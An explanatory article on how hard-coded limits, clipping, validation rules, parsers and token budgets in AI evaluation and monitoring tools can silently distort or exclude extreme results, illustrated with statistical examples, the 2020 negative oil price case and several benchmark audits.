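# How hard-coded assumptions in AI safety tools can exclude extreme outcomes

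## How a fixed limit removes an extreme outcome

A hard-coded limit is a bound, default or scale set in a tool's code or configuration, where people who use the tool's output do not normally see or revisit it. Software for testing and monitoring AI systems contains many such limits, including accepted input ranges, maximum scores, rating scales, chart axes, and budgets of time or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Most exist for sound practical reasons, but they cause problems with tail outcomes, rare results far outside the usual range, such as a very capable model or a very costly failure. Finding such results is a large part of a safety tool's purpose. Silent exclusion occurs when a limit removes or alters one of these results and nothing in the reported output shows it.

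### The tools, and the path of a result

An evaluation harness is the software that gives a model its tasks, runs it, scores the results and computes the statistics. *Inspect* is an open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset holds test cases, called samples, each with a prompt and either a target answer or guidance for grading. Solvers call the model and may give it tools or several turns. Scorers assess the final output by comparing text or by having a second language model, the judge model, grade it. Inspect records all of this in a log.

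A monitor is software that scores or flags the behaviour of a model in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines monitoring more broadly, as any measurement made after a system is deployed. Its six categories range from whether the system still works as intended to whether it promotes human flourishing. The report calls for measurement to continue after release because a model can behave differently under identical inputs and because controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use. Some extreme outcomes will presumably appear only in real use.

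Risk dashboards show decision-makers the results, typically by condensing many measurements into a few numbers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* announced the AI Dashboard, whose Risk Index averages a model's scores on six tests of hazardous behaviour, including resistance to jailbreaks and willingness to give false answers under pressure. The index runs from 0 to 100, and lower scores are safer.

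A result usually passes through an input check, a run, a score, a statistical fit, a display and a forecast before it informs a decision. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page from an independent organisation that measures what AI agents can do, shows most of these steps. METR runs an agent six independent times on each task, with a limit on tokens and time. After scoring, reviewers look for cheating and check whether the token budget was large enough. METR then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives the agent's chance of success on a task as a function of how long the task takes a human expert. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. METR plots each agent's time horizon as a point on a graph, and readers can make a forecast by extending the trend through the points.

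Each stage receives only the output of the stage before it. A forecaster who extends the trend line works from the plotted points and may never open a log, so a limit applied during the run can affect a multi-year forecast without the forecaster knowing the limit exists.

### What a limit can do to a result

Software may check its inputs and reject any value that breaks a rule on range or format. The rule can fit every value seen so far and still be wrong. In April 2020, oil futures settled at minus 37.63 dollars a barrel, and the US futures regulator, the CFTC, found that one broker's trading system was not set up to recognize negative prices. A rejection is much harder to notice when the program discards the record and carries on than when it halts.

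Code can also clip a value, replacing anything beyond the limit with the limit itself. If a formula gives a failure a severity of 14 and the scale ends at 10, the code records the failure as a 10. The statistics still include the failure, but not its original severity. An unusually large number of results at exactly 10 may be the only sign of clipping.

During the run, a limit on time, tokens, turns or cost can cut the model off before it finishes. According to *Setting Limits*, a page of the UK AI Security Institute's manual for Inspect, a sample that reaches a limit exits early without an error and still gets a score, nearly always "incorrect". A model that was one step from the solution therefore gets the same score as one that didn't know how to begin. This matters most for the strongest models on the hardest tasks. In March 2026, the institute published results suggesting that modest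 compute limits understate what models can do on cyber tasks.

An analyst or a program may drop a case from the statistics altogether, often after an error. In Inspect, an error in one sample makes the whole evaluation fail by default, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Handling Errors*, another page of the manual. Users can choose to tolerate errors in, say, up to 10% of samples. The failed samples then get no score, and a warning appears in both the terminal and the log viewer. If someone copies the average into a slide without the warning, readers of the slide can't tell that samples were dropped.

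Finally, the software can record a result correctly but fail to display it, because the chart's axis ends before that value or the summary page shows only averages. This is the easiest loss to repair, since the value is still in the log. Clipped or dropped values can't be recovered unless someone also kept the raw data.

### Why "at least 16 hours" says more than "16 hours"

Statisticians call a value censored when it lies beyond the range an instrument can measure. They know only that it lies past some point, so they record it as "at least" or "at most" that point. If the limit is 16 hours, recording such a value as "16 hours" instead of "at least 16 hours" rules out 20 or 200 hours without evidence. It also makes two models that both exceed the limit look equal, even though they may be far apart.

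The difference also affects the statistics. Suppose that testers want to estimate the average time agents work before making a first serious error. They run ten agents, each until its first error, and stop the test at 16 hours. Six agents err before then, after a combined 54 hours of work. The other four reach 16 hours without an error, which adds 64 hours.

An analyst who enters 16 for the last four agents gets 118/10, or 11.8 hours. One who drops them as incomplete gets 54/6, or 9 hours, which is a worse estimate because it leaves out the four best agents. Treating them as censored gives a much higher figure. If the chance of an error is the same in every hour, the maximum-likelihood estimate (the value that makes the observed data most probable) is the total hours worked divided by the number of errors, which is 118/6, or about 19.7 hours. The estimate is higher because a censored reading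 of 16 is evidence only that an error would come sometime after 16 hours, while an exact reading is evidence of an error at about 16 hours.

The correction requires knowing which cases hit the limit and what the limit was. A harness that records both loses some precision, but one that records a capped result as a plain "16" also makes the correction impossible. METR publishes its limit, noting that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

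### A worked example

How much damage a limit does depends on how much of the total lies beyond it, and that can be far more than the number of affected cases would suggest. Take losses that follow a Pareto distribution, a power law in which large values become rarer only slowly. With a minimum loss of 1 and an exponent $\alpha$ of 1.1, the chance that a loss $X$ exceeds some amount $x$ is

$$P(X > x) = x^{-1.1}, \qquad x \ge 1.$$

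The mean of such a distribution is $\alpha/(\alpha-1) = 1.1/0.1 = 11$. Most losses are much smaller, and half are below 1.9.

Now suppose that the software has a cap of 1,000. The chance that a loss exceeds it is $1000^{-1.1} = 10^{-3.3} \approx 0.000501$, or about one in 2,000. A programmer could reasonably regard that as a cap that hardly ever acts. But Taleb (2020), in *What You See and What You Don't See*, gives a formula for the part of a Pareto mean that comes from values above a cutoff $K$. For a minimum of 1 it is

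$$\frac{\alpha K^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha - 1} = 11 \times 1000^{-0.1} \approx 11 \times 0.501 \approx 5.51.$$

So one loss in 2,000 carries half of the mean. Those rare losses average 11,000 each. All the others together supply the remaining 5.49.

If the software clips losses, it records every loss above the cap as 1,000. These losses then contribute $1000 \times 0.000501 \approx 0.50$ to the mean instead of 5.51, so the mean is $5.49 + 0.50 = 5.99$. If the software drops the losses above the cap, the mean of the remaining cases is $5.487 / (1 - 0.000501) \approx 5.49$. Either way, the reported average loss is about half the true average.

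Raising the cap brings the clipped mean closer to the true mean of 11, but slowly. For a cap of $K$, the clipped mean is $11 - 10K^{-0.1}$, so a cap of one million, a thousand times higher, gives only 8.49. The cap must be roughly $4 \times 10^{19}$ for the clipped mean to come within 1% of the true mean.

The clipped mean also looks precise. Clipped losses have a standard deviation of about 33, so with 10,000 of them the standard error of the mean is about 0.33, and an analyst would report a 95% interval from about 5.3 to 6.6. The true mean is 15 standard errors away. Collecting more data would narrow the interval but not correct the error.

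The problem nearly disappears when the tail is thinner. In an exponential distribution, the chance of exceeding a value shrinks by a constant factor with each additional unit. If such a distribution has the same minimum of 1 and the same mean of 11, a cap of 1,000 has no measurable effect. Exponential losses would practically never come near 1,000, so for a fairer comparison the table also includes a cap of 77, which about one in 2,000 of them exceeds.

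| Distribution of losses | Cap | Share above the cap | True mean | Mean after clipping | Mean after dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, exponent 1.1 | 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 11 | 5.99 | 5.49 |
| Pareto, exponent 1.5 | 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 3 | 2.94 | 2.91 |
| Exponential | 1,000 | 4 in 10⁴⁴ | 11 | 11.00 | 11.00 |
| Exponential | 77 | 1 in 2,000 | 11 | 10.995 | 10.96 |

The limit removes the same share of cases in the first and last rows, but it cuts the mean by about half in one and by well under 1% in the other. To judge whether a limit matters, one therefore has to know something about the size of what it removes as well as how often it acts.

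Even with no cap in the code, a finite data set is limited by its own largest value. By Taleb's formula, with an exponent of 1.1 and 1,000 observations, on average about 51% of the true mean comes from losses larger than any in the data. For a normal distribution, the corresponding part is only about 0.003 standard deviations, a tenth of ordinary sampling error. Taleb points out that the average of a heavy-tailed data set is still right in expectation, because an occasional data set contains a value large enough to offset the low averages of the others. But the average is usually too low, as it was in about 80% of simulated sets of 1,000 observations at an exponent of 1.25. A hard-coded cap removes the occasional enormous values, so the estimate becomes too low in expectation as well.

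### When clipping is good statistics

Tools without limits also have problems. An agent can get stuck on a task it can't realistically complete, and a command can hang forever, which is why Inspect's manual recommends limits for this kind of test. Range checks catch corrupt records, such as a duration in milliseconds where the software expects seconds. A single bad reading can also distort an average. If 99 readings are 10 and someone types the hundredth as 1,000,000, the mean is about 10,010, which is far from every reading in the data.

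Robust statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with outliers, goes further and clips genuine readings on purpose. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) explains that extreme readings make the ordinary average erratic from one data set to the next. Clipping pulls those readings in, which biases the average but also makes it far steadier, and the gain in steadiness can outweigh the bias.

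In the version analysed, the analyst splits the data into two halves and uses the first to set a lower and an upper limit, so that only a small fraction of its readings fall outside them. The analyst then clips the second half to those limits and averages it. For $N$ readings with standard deviation $\sigma$, if all one knows is that the variance is finite, an error bound that fails at most one time in a million is about $1000\,\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ for the ordinary average. For the clipped average it is about $51\,\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, provided that there are enough readings for the method to apply. This large improvement comes from the same operation that halved the mean in the Pareto example.

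This method sets its limits from the data, and the fraction of readings beyond them shrinks as the data grow. The limits therefore move outward and the bias fades, whereas a cap of 1,000 chosen by a programmer stays at 1,000. The proof also requires finite variance, which a Pareto distribution has only if its exponent is above 2.

Lugosi and Mendelson show that when the variance is infinite and an analyst knows only the size of some lower moment, no method can guarantee an error below a certain bound. At an exponent of 1.1, halving that error takes more than 2,000 times as much data, compared with four times as much when the variance is finite. An analyst can do better by assuming a particular shape for the tail, but the answer then depends on that assumption.

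Clipping is defensible when the extreme readings are mostly mistakes, or when the user wants a typical value, such as the usual response time of a server. It is also harmless when the tail adds little to the total. It fails when the extreme readings are real and the question concerns total harm or the worst case, as it often does in safety work. A constant in a configuration file is a poor way to settle whether losses from AI failures behave more like the first row of the table or the last, because that is an empirical question.

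### Leaving an outcome out and calling it unlikely

Someone who believes that losses above 1,000 are too improbable to matter may be right. If that person writes down a probability, such as one in 10,000, colleagues can ask where the number came from, compare it with past cases and argue for a different one. The outcome also stays in the expected-loss calculation. A loss of one million at that probability adds 100 to the expected loss, which may be more than all the other outcomes combined.

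A cap has the same effect as assigning zero probability to every outcome beyond it, though possibly nobody holds that view. The programmer who set the cap may have wanted to keep a chart readable and had no opinion about large losses.

Zero also differs from a small probability because no evidence can raise it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the prior odds of an outcome by how many times likelier the evidence is if the outcome is real than if it is not, so prior odds of zero stay at zero. Evidence that is a thousand times likelier if the outcome is real would raise a probability of one in 10,000 to about 9%.

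A bound can be appropriate in a model of extreme losses. A company's possible losses are finite, so a Pareto distribution with no upper limit overstates the risk. The bound can be explicit, as in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015), which deals with data whose tail looks so heavy that even the mean seems infinite, as often happens with operational losses. The method assumes a maximum possible loss $H$, transforms the data to a scale with no upper limit, fits the tail there and then transforms back to obtain a finite mean. Because $H$ appears in the formula, a reader who thinks it is ten times too low can substitute another value and see how much the mean changes.

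## Validation rules that reject unexpected values

A validation rule checks a value before the rest of a program uses it. It usually checks the value's type (such as a number rather than text), range (between a minimum and a maximum) and format (such as a date written year first). The programmer also decides what happens to a value that fails. The program can raise an error and stop, substitute a default, keep the last good value, or discard the record and continue.

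This choice matters a great deal when the value is extreme but real. Suppose a price feed has a rule against negative prices, and five prices arrive in the order 12, 8, 3, −6 and −30.

| Action on failure | Prices the user receives | Average | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 12, 8, 3, −6, −30 | −2.6 | −30 |
| Raise an error | 12, 8, 3, then an error | none | none |
| Substitute 0 | 12, 8, 3, 0, 0 | 4.6 | 0 |
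| Keep the last good value | 12, 8, 3, 3, 3 | 5.8 | 3 |
| Discard | 12, 8, 3 | 7.7 | 3 |

Only raising an error shows users that something is wrong, but it also leaves them without prices when they most need them, which is one reason programmers avoid it. Keeping the last good value is probably the most misleading action, because the price seems to have steadied at 3 when it is collapsing.

Some AI tests substitute defaults too. *ABCD* (2026), a study of bias in multiple-choice tests, searches each model's output with a series of patterns and picks a random answer if the model has not produced one. The patterns work on about 98% of outputs for most models, but only 70–80% for two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting faults such as missing spaces. On questions with four options, a model that answers everything correctly but has a quarter of its answers replaced at random would score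 about 81%, which would not look suspicious.

### Negative oil prices at Interactive Brokers

In April 2020, Interactive Brokers' system could not recognize negative oil prices, according to the CFTC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021). The firm's customers held two kinds of crude oil futures that settle in cash, so a buyer gains if oil rises, loses if it falls and never receives any oil. Both took their final price from the benchmark US contract, which settled on 20 April at minus $37.63 a barrel, meaning that the seller pays the buyer to take the oil.

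A system called Ticker Farm supplied market prices to customers' screens and to the firm's other software. It rejected negative prices as errors, so customers did not see them properly and could not place orders at prices below zero. Once the price fell below zero, customers who had bought futures could not enter orders to sell them either.

The firm also had a credit system that valued each account continuously and normally sold a customer's positions automatically when the account no longer covered the required deposit. But this system got its prices from the same feed, so it overstated the value of accounts that held these futures and did not try to sell positions in those that were already short of money.

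Prices traded below zero for 22 minutes that afternoon. The firm estimated its customers' losses at more than $82.57 million and said it compensated 272 customers, an average of about $304,000 each. The compensation covered the fall from zero to minus $37.63 a barrel, or $37,630 per 1,000-barrel contract. The CFTC ordered the firm to pay a $1.75 million penalty and more than $82.57 million in restitution, which it had already paid.

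It is hard to say how much of the loss the rejected prices caused. The customers had bet on oil and would have lost money even if the software had worked, and some would not have sold within 22 minutes. The firm compensated only those who had been logged in while prices were negative, a rough way to identify those who might have acted.

The negative price was foreseeable. The exchange's owner, CME Group, issued notices about negative prices on 3, 8 and 15 April, and the last offered firms a place to test their systems. Interactive Brokers had written some of the necessary changes and begun testing them, but had not yet changed the setting that would let its system accept negative oil prices. It had a workable fix within two days of the losses. The CFTC found poor supervision because staff knew that the limit might soon be wrong, yet it was still in force 17 days after the first notice.

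### A margin formula with the same assumption

While reviewing the day's trades, the firm found a second defect. Customers who want to open a futures position must have a deposit, called margin, in their account. On 20 April, the firm's own requirement for one of the two contracts was $8,462.50. Its software, however, asked for the lesser of that amount and the value of the contract. For a price of $p$ dollars a barrel and 1,000 barrels, the formula was

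$$\text{margin} = \min(1000p,\ 8462.50).$$

The cap on margin was presumably meant to reflect the most a buyer could lose. If a price can't go below zero, someone who buys a contract worth $2,500 can lose at most $2,500, and there is no reason to demand more margin than that. The cap had no effect until oil fell below about $8.46 a barrel, which may be why the defect had gone unnoticed.

At $2.50 a barrel, the software required $2,500 per contract instead of $8,462.50, so a customer with $85,000 could open 34 contracts instead of 10. Each contract bought at that price and held to settlement lost $40,130, so the customer would have lost about $1.36 million instead of $401,300. The CFTC confirms that customers could open more than three times as many contracts as the normal requirement would have allowed.

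The required deposit shrank as the danger grew. At 10 cents a barrel it was only $100, although the possible loss was larger than ever relative to the deposit. The assumption that prices stay above zero was in at least two places, and the deposit formula relied on it without stating it as a rule. Because the formula did not reject anything, engineers who tested only whether the price feed accepted negative numbers would not have found the problem.

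### Negative interest rates and low ozone readings

British banks had to check their own software for a similar assumption before it did harm. On 12 October 2020, Sam Woods, the head of the Bank of England's supervision of banks and insurers, wrote to the banks' chief executives. The letter, Woods (2020), *Information request*, asked whether their systems, particularly their technology, could handle a zero or negative Bank Rate, the Bank's official interest rate.

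Woods (2021) summarised the replies in *Feedback* the following February. Firms reported that they could already handle rates close to zero, to at least two decimal places, but most would have to change something to handle a negative rate. Many could manage one in their wholesale business, where systems were often newer and staff had dealt with negative rates abroad. However, many firms had old retail systems that could not accept a negative number as a reference rate. Several expected tracker mortgages, whose interest rate follows Bank Rate directly, to need the most work.

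Most firms would need up to six months to put workarounds in place and up to twelve to eighteen months to make permanent changes. Woods concluded that introducing a negative rate in less than six months would increase operational risks and could threaten the soundness of some firms. Old software had therefore limited monetary policy in practice. The Bank learned about this limit from a questionnaire while a negative rate was still only a possibility, and firms had months to prepare.

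NASA's software flagged very low satellite ozone readings over Antarctica but did not delete them, contrary to a well-known story about the ozone hole. Time's *The Heat Is On* told readers that NASA's computers had been programmed to dismiss such readings, and that NASA found the hole in its records only after British scientists reported it in 1985. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, a history by two NASA scientists, explain that the software relied on 21 standard ozone profiles, which ran from 200 to 650 Dobson units (a measure of the total amount of ozone overhead), and flagged values far outside that range because it could not process them reliably. Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, puts the cutoff at 180 units. By the NASA scientists' account, the team noticed the problem in June 1984, within hours of processing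 the October 1983 data. It then compared the readings with those of a ground station at the South Pole, which wrongly showed about twice as much ozone, and this delayed the team by several months. The team submitted a conference abstract in December 1984, five months before the British paper appeared. Joe Farman, who led the British work, was more critical. In an interview that a reader quotes below Schmidt's article, he said that the software had flagged something like 70% of that October's data and that nobody was looking. The two sides disagree about how attentive NASA was, but not about whether the values survived. Because NASA still had the readings, it could process them again with profiles extended to lower ozone levels.

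### How a parser makes a working model look broken

AI evaluation software applies format rules to a model's answers. A parser searches the model's free-text response for the answer, often with a regular expression, which is a pattern describing the characters to look for. If the response does not fit the pattern, the scorer has no answer to compare with the correct one, and many evaluation programs then mark the response wrong.

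In *When the Ruler is Broken*, Garware and Zisad (2026) measured the effect on one of their earlier systems. They had trained TinyLlama-1.1B, a small open model, on 450 labelled examples to report details such as threat type and severity from computer security log entries. They retrained it, ran it on 50 unseen entries, and scored each output with both of two parsers.

The strict parser followed the original software and searched for the field name THREAT_TYPE, in upper or lower case. The model wrote "Threat Type", with a space instead of an underscore, so the parser found no threat type in any output. It ran to the end without a warning, and the model's measured accuracy was 0%. With a more tolerant parser, which accepts a space, a hyphen or an underscore, accuracy was 76%. Both parsers could read the "Severity" field, and severity accuracy was 58% under both, which suggests that the model's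 outputs were fine and the fault lay in the search for one field name.

The error would also have distorted a comparison between models. Anthropic's much larger Claude Sonnet, which had no special training for the task, scored 88% with the tolerant scoring. Someone relying on the strict parser would have put the small model 88 points behind Sonnet instead of 12.

With only 50 entries, the 95% interval around the 76% runs from about 63% to 86%, still far above zero. More seriously, the tolerant parser also converts detailed labels into 13 broad categories, which the strict one does not, so the underscore may not account for all 76 points. Garware and Zisad did not measure how often the tolerant parser gives credit for a wrong answer. They also don't explain why their original evaluation reported 68% using the software that the strict parser imitates. If retraining changed how the model writes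 the field name, then a parser that worked on one version of the model failed completely on the next.

The problem extends beyond one small model. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audits eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One benchmark reports several scores for the same outputs, with none marked as official. On it, the model Primus-Merged scores 0.3% if the whole output must match the correct answer and 80.0% if only the beginning must match.

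In another of their cases, a range check and a lenient parser together gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a misleadingly low score on the benchmark SecEval. SecEval allows five tokens per answer, but the cloud service that ran the model required at least 16, so it rejected every request and returned an error message. SecEval's parser was too lenient and graded the error messages as answers, which hid the rejections. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% because stray letters in the messages sometimes matched the correct option. With a budget of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

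Stronger models also lose points for formatting errors. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest in linguistic reasoning, scores answers by their position, so one missing line can cause later answers to be marked wrong. After light repairs to the output format, Claude Opus's score rose from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0. The repairs did not lower any model's score.

Following format instructions is a useful skill and worth testing, but it should not affect a score meant to measure something else. Berriche and colleagues checked their eight benchmarks and found that none was intended to measure format. Mixing the two is especially bad in tests for dangerous skills, where a score that is wrongly low makes a model look safer than it is. Software that drops unreadable answers can instead make scores too high. Gemma-4, a Google model, got 100% on one task because only two of its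 1,000 answers were readable and both were right.

### Correct solutions that nobody expected

A grader can also process an answer correctly but reject it because the grader's author had a different solution in mind. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. A researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others involved chance and could not be reproduced exactly. The model scored 95% after corrections and with software that gave it more freedom to act.

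Only part of that rise can come from the grading. Princeton HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard*, the benchmark's leaderboard page, attributes the rise mainly to the new agent software, and also to manual corrections to a few grades. The leaderboard's maintainers now consider CORE-Bench solved.

In another test, Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking under an airline's rules. It found a loophole that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution, and the grader recorded a failure. Anthropic recommends grading what an agent produced instead of the steps it took, because agents regularly find valid methods that the test's designers had not thought of. But this is not always enough, because the outcome itself can be unexpected, as it was in the booking test.

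Such rejections matter more as models improve. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of a programming benchmark on which the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The auditors examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solves 30% of the problems fails mostly because of its own limitations, but when a model solves 80.9%, faulty tests could account for most of the remaining 19%, making the best models look as if they have stopped improving.

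### Which answers parsers reject

Parsers reject some models' answers far more often than others', which does more damage than random rejection would. Random rejection would shrink the sample and lower every model's score by a similar amount. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) ran 36 open models on 15 tasks and told each model to end with "Final answer:" and its answer. Larger models generally made fewer format errors, but there were exceptions. On mathematics problems with free-form answers, more than 60% of the outputs of Llama-3 70B, the largest of the four Llama-3 models in the study, were unreadable to the parser. This lowered the model's accuracy by 29 points, compared with less than one point for the 8B version.

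The software also failed to recognize some correct answers that it had successfully extracted. Qwen-3 32B lost about 24 points on multiple-choice questions and fell 18 places in the ranking, almost entirely for this reason. Counting only parsing failures therefore understates how much rigid rules affect a score.

For the study of extreme behaviour, the content of rejected outputs matters more than their number. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) used a parser that failed on 1.3% of outputs, including contradictory answers, answers buried in thousands of tokens, and endless repetitions of a single character. The study concluded that these were genuine faults of the models and excluded them from its accuracy figures for that reason. This seems backwards, because a model's accuracy score doesn't fall when it breaks down completely on a problem.

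Validation rules can also reject refusals and hedged answers, though a tester may want to know that a model is unwilling to give a simple verdict. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), models had to label people's behaviour "good" or "bad". Claude 3.7 Sonnet often gave answers that the parser could not read, because it declined to judge anyone on so little information. *AMEL* (2026), which tests whether earlier messages in a conversation sway a model's yes-or-no judgments, could not parse 7.09% of 84,088 responses. Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6 produced about two thirds of these failures, with long "it depends" answers.

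*AMEL* also found that the failure rate differed between its experimental conditions by far more than chance would explain. The reported figures imply only a weak association, about 0.03 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). With so many responses, even a small difference is statistically significant.

Other studies had very few rejections. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of bias in judge models, logged and excluded any output without a clear score from 1 to 10. Fewer than 3% of each judge's outputs failed this check, and the rate for each kind of failure differed by no more than one percentage point between ordinary and altered inputs. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) used a tolerant parser that labeled unreadable verdicts "unknown", and none of its 72,620 verdicts received that label. A well-made parser can evidently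 handle short verdicts in a requested format, but long answers from a model under test are harder to parse.

A parser with a low overall failure rate may give accurate averages but still undercount rare events. For example, it might process 100,000 responses, of which 100 show some severe behaviour. If it rejects 2% of the ordinary responses and half of the severe ones, perhaps because the severe ones are long and strange, it rejects only 2.05% of all responses. Yet the severe behaviour appears in 0.05% of the readable responses, half its true rate of 0.1%. A comparison accurate to one percentage point would not detect this difference.

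None of these studies measured whether parsers reject severe behaviour more often than ordinary behaviour. The evidence shows that parsers sometimes reject refusals, hedged answers and breakdowns in particular, and it is reasonable to suspect that they would also reject some severe behaviour. Finding out requires reading the rejected outputs, which is possible only if the software has kept them.

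Some bad outputs also get past the parser. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), judge models sometimes returned a correctly structured but empty reply, which a format check accepts. A parser can also reverse a verdict. In an early run for *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the parser recorded 190 answers as CORRECT and none as INCORRECT because it found "correct" inside "incorrect". The researchers noticed only because a very small model had apparently scored 100% on a trivia test. If the true score had been 90%, they might well have missed the mistake.

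When testers can't recover what rejected outputs meant, they can at least report a range. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measures how often a judge model changes its verdict when testers rewrite the safety policy it applies. For one judge, Gemini-Flash, 153 of 735 comparisons were unreadable. The study reports one figure that excludes these and another that counts them all as changed verdicts. For example, if the judge had changed its verdict in 58 of the 582 readable comparisons, the two figures would be 10% and 29%. Counting all 153 as unchanged would lower the bottom of the range to 8%. Reported alone, the 10% would look like a firm measurement even though more than a fifth of the comparisons were unreadable.

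## Time limits, errors and missing scores in evaluation harnesses

An evaluation run can end without a score because it used up its budget before producing an answer, hit a software error, or finished but got no usable grade from the judge model. The harness needs a rule for how each of these cases affects the average, and people who read the average rarely see that rule.

### The limits in Inspect

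Inspect's manual, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes six limits that users can set on each sample.

| Limit | What it counts | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Time | All clock time, including waiting | A slow model service uses up the agent's time |
| Working time | Clock time minus waiting, for example for an overloaded service | It misses some kinds of work, so a run can last much longer than the limit |
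| Messages | Every message in the conversation, including replies from tools | One call to the model often adds several messages |
| Turns | Calls to the model | A very long call counts the same as a short one |
| Tokens | By default, everything the model reads and writes | The model reads the same text again on every turn |
| Cost | Dollars, calculated from token prices | The user must supply prices for every model |

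The choice between a time limit and a working limit matters because the speed of a model service varies. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* mentions that pass rates seemed to change with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the service, though the company did not test this formally. A working limit removes most of this effect. AISI still advises users to set a time limit alongside it, since Inspect can't track everything an agent does in the background.

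Token limits can be much tighter than they look. Suppose that each turn adds 2,000 tokens to a conversation and the model rereads the whole conversation every time. After $n$ turns, it has used about

$$2000\,(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = 1000\,n(n+1)$$

tokens. A limit of 500,000 therefore allows only 22 turns, when the conversation itself is just 44,000 tokens long. Doubling the limit to a million allows 32 turns instead of 44. Users can avoid this by counting only the tokens that the model writes, or by giving the tokens it reads a lower weight. Two evaluations with "a limit of 500,000 tokens" may thus allow very different amounts of work.

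Inspect nearly always marks a run that reaches a limit as incorrect, and the average score doesn't show which runs failed for lack of tokens. An analyst can later work out which ones probably did from the log, which records the number of turns, the token limit and the tokens counted against it.

### What a success rate means when a limit ends some runs

Suppose an agent makes 200 attempts at a set of tasks. It succeeds in 80, finishes with a wrong answer in 60, and hits the token limit in the other 60. The harness reports a success rate of 80/200, or 40%.

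Without a limit, the 60 unfinished attempts could all have failed or all have succeeded, so the success rate would be between 40% (80/200) and 70% (140/200). Counting only finished attempts gives 57% (80/140). That figure is correct if the unfinished attempts would have succeeded as often as the finished ones, which is doubtful. It is too high if the agent mostly ran out of tokens on tasks that were too hard for it. It could also be too low, for example if the agent quickly gives wrong answers to problems it can't solve and works for a long time on those it can.

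The usual margin of error doesn't cover this uncertainty. For 80 successes in 200 attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 47%. It allows for chance variation between sets of 200 attempts run under the same limit.

Comparisons between agents can also go wrong. Suppose a second agent succeeds in 84 attempts, fails in 106 and runs out of tokens in 10. Its reported success rate of 42% is slightly higher than the first agent's, but without a token limit its rate could be at most 47%, while the first agent's could reach 70%.

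The reported 40% is a valid measure of how often the agent succeeds within that budget. Counting unfinished runs as failures is cautious when testing whether an agent is reliable enough to use, but not when testing for dangerous skills.

### How success changes with the token budget

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports how models performed on private sets of hacking tasks with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and the security company Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the larger budgets than older ones did.

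Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two points, so each doubling would add around 5.4 percentage points. The next 5.4 points would require 100 million tokens.

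These budgets are affordable for a single run. At the 50 million limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Testing many tasks several times each is more expensive. At that average, an evaluation of 200 attempts would cost about $2,000.

Hacking tasks could be a special case, because an agent can usually tell whether an attack has worked. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested a wider range of subjects in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with larger budgets than usual.

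| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Work on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
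| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Only HealthBench is clearly insensitive to the token budget, since increasing it about 600-fold had almost no effect. The study less than doubled the budgets for the two programming benchmarks, partly because it started from the upper end of the range of published budgets. Those ranges are wide, starting at about 0.9 million tokens for Terminal-Bench and 0.5 million for SWE-Bench Pro. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of related work, reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. The two results are compatible, and they show how much the measured effect depends on the budget used as a baseline. On Terminal-Bench, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens.

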